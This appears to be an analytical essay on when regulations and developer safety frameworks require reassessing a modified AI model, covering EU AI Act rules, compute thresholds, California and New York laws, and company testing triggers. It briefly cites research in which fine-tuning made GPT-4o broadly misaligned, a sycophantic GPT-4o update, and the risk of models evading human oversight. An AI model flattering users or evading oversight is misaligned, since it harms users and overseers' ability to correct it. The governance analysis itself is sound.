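Evaluators can give an old test result partial weight, but a company needs a yes-or-no answer on whether it must reassess a changed model. Laws and company policies provide that answer by defining the unit to be assessed and specifying which changes require a new assessment. These rules differ so much that the same update can create a new model under one rule but not under another.

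### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as lifts or medical devices, and systems that serve listed purposes such as border control or education. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The unit assessed is a whole system with an intended purpose, and a language model may be only one part of it.

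A "substantial modification" ends the assessment. Under Article 3(23), which Ferrario quotes, a change to a system already on the market is substantial if

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the intended purpose.

Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the modified system should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment. Its wording is slightly broader because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture.

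Most of these duties do not apply yet. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, became applicable on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ferrario's hospital triage system shows how hard the test can be to apply. Its provider retrains it overnight during a disease outbreak, and also adds explanations that tell doctors what would have given a patient higher priority, such as a different age or severity score. Clinicians later find these useless for talking to families, because the explanations and results for different patients have come to match trivially. The hospital's own engineers have also been changing the system through an interface that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists that it is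 still the same system, but many clinicians want a full and costly re-assessment.

The system's purpose is still triage, so whether it needs a new assessment depends on whether the provider planned the changes and whether they affect compliance. Useless explanations plausibly affect compliance, because the Act requires transparency and human oversight. The engineers' changes may also shift responsibility to the hospital, because under Article 25 anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

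The outbreak could have made the system less reliable before anybody retrained it, because the patients no longer resembled those in its training data. That would not count as a modification, since nobody had changed the system. The provider would have to notice the problem through post-market monitoring, the continuing checks that the Act requires after sale.

### Two systems at one time

The provider in Ferrario's example has sold licences to twelve institutions. If inspectors find a fault in one hospital's version, they need to know whether the other eleven must act too. Ferrario argues that the Act has a rule for whether a system stays the same over time, but no test of its own for whether two systems are the same at one moment. It largely leaves that question to the laws on particular products, and no such law covers systems that are high-risk only because of their listed purpose.

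Ferrario's second example is a public tender for face recognition at two airports. One vendor offers two systems that use the same open-source models and have passed the same conformity procedures, but charges much more for the faster one. The authorities consider the two equivalent because passengers are queuing anyway, while the vendor calls the faster one a substantially different product. By Ferrario's criterion, the two could count as different if their commitments include speed, because the faster one may then be at a different level.

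Product laws contain tests of this kind. EU medical device rules let a manufacturer use clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. But the test compares whole devices, and Ferrario points out that two products being the same does not necessarily mean that the AI components inside them are the same. For example, two scanners could be clinically equivalent while running different models.

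Suppose a school grades essays with a system built on A1, and the system's provider wants to replace A1 with A2. The provider needs no new assessment if it planned and assessed the replacement in advance, or if the replacement affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose. The same test applies to replacing A1 with A3, although A3 has none of A1's weights. A customer who sells a rival grading system built on A4 needs a separate conformity assessment, and the Act has no explicit rule for showing that the two systems are the same.

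### One provider, one model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of the systems people build with them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

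As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

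The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore takes a broad view, in which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and all later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. B, A1 and A2 are then stages of one model, and the quantised copy is also part of that model if the developer itself made it.

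A3 is harder to classify. The guidelines mention distillation as a way that a provider develops "a model", which suggests that A3 could be another stage of the same model. But if the developer gave A3 its own large pre-training run before the distillation, a new lifecycle presumably began with that run.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Counting a long series of versions as one model makes one company responsible for all of them, but the company must still keep its evidence current. It cannot reuse A1's test results for A2 just because the two count as one model.

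The rules for counting compute also depend on how a new model descends from earlier ones. When a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher does not count, but the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data does. Suppose A2 took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, A3's own training took 6 × 10²⁴, and A2 used 1 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data for A3. If A3 is a separate model, its total is 7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, even if it can do nearly everything A2 can. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk on other grounds.

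### When an outsider's changes make a new model

A developer who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute by

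$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If A1 has 100 billion weights and its training used 30 trillion tokens, then C is 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A third of that is 6 × 10²⁴. To exceed it, a customer would have to fine-tune all of A1's weights on more than 10 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, already a large project for most companies, would use a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

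If the customer doesn't know A1's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

A customer who exceeds the limit takes on duties that mostly concern the modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the customer must notify the Commission and assess the risk. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

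Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to changes in safety. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 training examples. Assuming 500 tokens per example, one pass over that many examples would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a model of A1's size, roughly three million times less than the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a case as a significant change, but a small customer would have little reason to expect this. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold and that it may revise its approach.

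The guidelines do not cover merges of two models that share an ancestor, such as A4. Merging weights takes almost no compute, so whether A4 exceeds the limit depends on what other compute counts. A4 is far below the limit if only the customer's fine-tuning counts as the modification, but far above it if the customer must count all the compute behind the weights it merged in, because that includes A1's original training.

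### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to meet their duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to complete a full risk assessment before release and submit a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

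The chapter uses the word "model" in more than one sense. In a risk assessment, it means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. In a comparison between models, it means a single version. This distinction is sensible because comparing mixtures of versions with different safeguards would be meaningless.

A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the justification no longer holds. The grounds may be a change to the model, such as further training that materially alters what it can do or tends to do, new tools, or more computing power per answer. They may also be a serious incident with a similar model or an improvement in testing methods that casts doubt on the old results. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must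 finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

These rules might not have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because they concern systemic risks and a model that flatters individual users is at most a borderline case. The four systemic risks that every signatory must consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale harmful manipulation.

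The chapter also lets a company rely on an earlier model's assessment. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The company must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

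- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasons to think it higher.

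If a model passes for a given risk, its developer need not have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access for that risk afterwards. The developer also need not publish the summary of its Model Report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly update. It must still submit a Model Report that explains why the conditions hold.

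The test does not depend on ancestry, so A3 could qualify with A2 as its reference, and so could a model unrelated to A2. This avoids many disputes over what counts as descent. But the benchmarks measure only capabilities, so they could miss weakened refusals. The third condition covers refusals, but it counts only differences the company knows about or has reason to suspect, so a company that tests less may find the condition easier to meet.

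Because of the exemption for older models, a company can rely on a reference that never went through the full assessment. A reference can also lose its status, for example after an incident. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped. This safeguard is useful because most of the recalled predicates in the medical-device study were recalled only after regulators had cleared the devices that relied on them.

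### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

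The California law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. For a frontier-scale A2, that decision would depend on a criterion its own developer wrote. Outsiders can at least read the criterion and compare it with the developer's conduct. Glukhov wants roughly the same from anyone who makes claims about "the same model". A3 would count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeded the limit. It is less clear whether the customer who made A4 must count the compute that A1's developer used.

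The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and any model distilled from one at a compute cost of more than $5 million, so an A3 above that threshold would have inherited A2's legal status. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The clause is still a rare example of a legislature defining a unit partly by descent, and it avoids the gap in the EU's counting rules, which leave out the teacher's training.

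Illinois's SB 315 takes the developer as its unit and provides for an annual audit, which falls due whether or not A2 counts as a new model. How useful the audit is for a particular model depends on what the auditor examines. A developer can follow its procedures and still release a worse model if those procedures don't test for the property that got worse.

### Developers' own triggers

Early company policies relied heavily on compute and time to decide when to test models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they typically scheduled tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's first draft, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's framework of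 May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

These rules are easy to check, but further training that changes a model's manner may use very little compute. If A2's training added 1% to A1's total, none of the compute triggers would apply. The time limits would eventually require a new test, possibly months after A2's release.

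All three companies have since revised their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the doubling rule and instead covered changes that made an existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. It specifically included updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. This is closer to what matters for safety, and it would cover A3 if A3 turned out to be surprisingly capable. But a company has to test a model to learn that its gains are unexpected, so under a rule like this it would need to run quick screening tests on every version.

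In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier framework remained the foundation. The new framework covers models OpenAI has released and some it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

### Safety cases for training runs

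In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

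OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that a frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if the developer has made a safety case for it. The unit being assessed is then the training run, and the assessment happens before there is a finished model to test. Assessing the run this early makes sense because a model that can use tools during training may cause harm before it is finished.

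A safety case made at the start of a run may not stay valid until the end, because misalignment can emerge within a few dozen steps, as it did in the insecure-code experiments. Developers would therefore need to check the case against new checkpoints and decide in advance which results would stop the run.

A training run is also too narrow a unit to cover many later changes to a model. The proposal would cover A2 if its further training included frontier reinforcement learning. It might not cover A3, because distilling A3 from A2 doesn't require such training, and it would not cover A4, which is made by averaging weights. A safety case for a run concerns the context of training, which has its own tools and safeguards, so it would not show that the resulting model is safe for the public to use.

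### Which rules allow gradual drift

| Regime | Unit | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | A system with an intended purpose | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same test as A2 | Separate assessment for the customer's system |
| EU general-purpose guidelines | One provider's model, from pre-training onwards | Same model | Unclear; probably new if it had its own large pre-training run | New provider if the change is significant; unclear how to count compute |
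| EU Code of Practice | All relevant versions, or one version in comparisons | New assessment if the old justification no longer holds | May use A2 as a reference | Applies if the customer has signed and provides a model with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Depends on the developer's published criterion | Covered if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Unclear whose compute counts |
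| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Next annual audit | Next annual audit | Depends on whether the law covers the customer |
| OpenAI's proposal | A frontier reinforcement-learning run | Covered if its training includes such a run | Not covered by distillation alone | Not covered by merging alone |

In the earlier example of ten releases, each slightly worse than the last, the high-risk rules offer some protection because they compare a system with fixed requirements instead of its predecessor. If the essay-grading system's provider has committed to an error rate of at most 5%, a series of small updates that raises it to 10% will affect compliance. The protection is weaker where a requirement has no numerical threshold, and weaker still if the provider planned monthly retraining in the original assessment without limiting the total change.

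Compute thresholds are more permissive. Ten updates that each add 5% to a model's total compute raise it by only 63%, so even OpenAI's old doubling rule would not have required a test. The EU's one-third rule could allow drift across several companies. If three firms modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute of the version it received, the total more than doubles but no firm passes the threshold. The rule would prevent this if "the original model" always meant the first in the chain, but the guidelines don't specify that.

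In California, whether a developer must publish a new report depends on the baseline it chooses. If it compares each release with the previous one, it might truthfully say that none of the ten releases was substantially modified. If it compares each release with the last version it reported on, the changes add up until they require a new report.

The Code of Practice has a similar gap. It appears to let a similarly safe model become the reference for the next one, and each comparison allows minor increases. Two other provisions limit how far these increases can add up. Signatories must judge every model's risks against acceptance criteria they have set in advance, so a chain of favourable comparisons isn't enough by itself. Each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. A developer could use that list to limit the total change since A1, for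 example by committing to a new assessment once a model's success rate on hacking tasks is 5 percentage points above A1's. If each release after A1 gained one point, the fifth would require a new assessment, even though no single gain had looked important.
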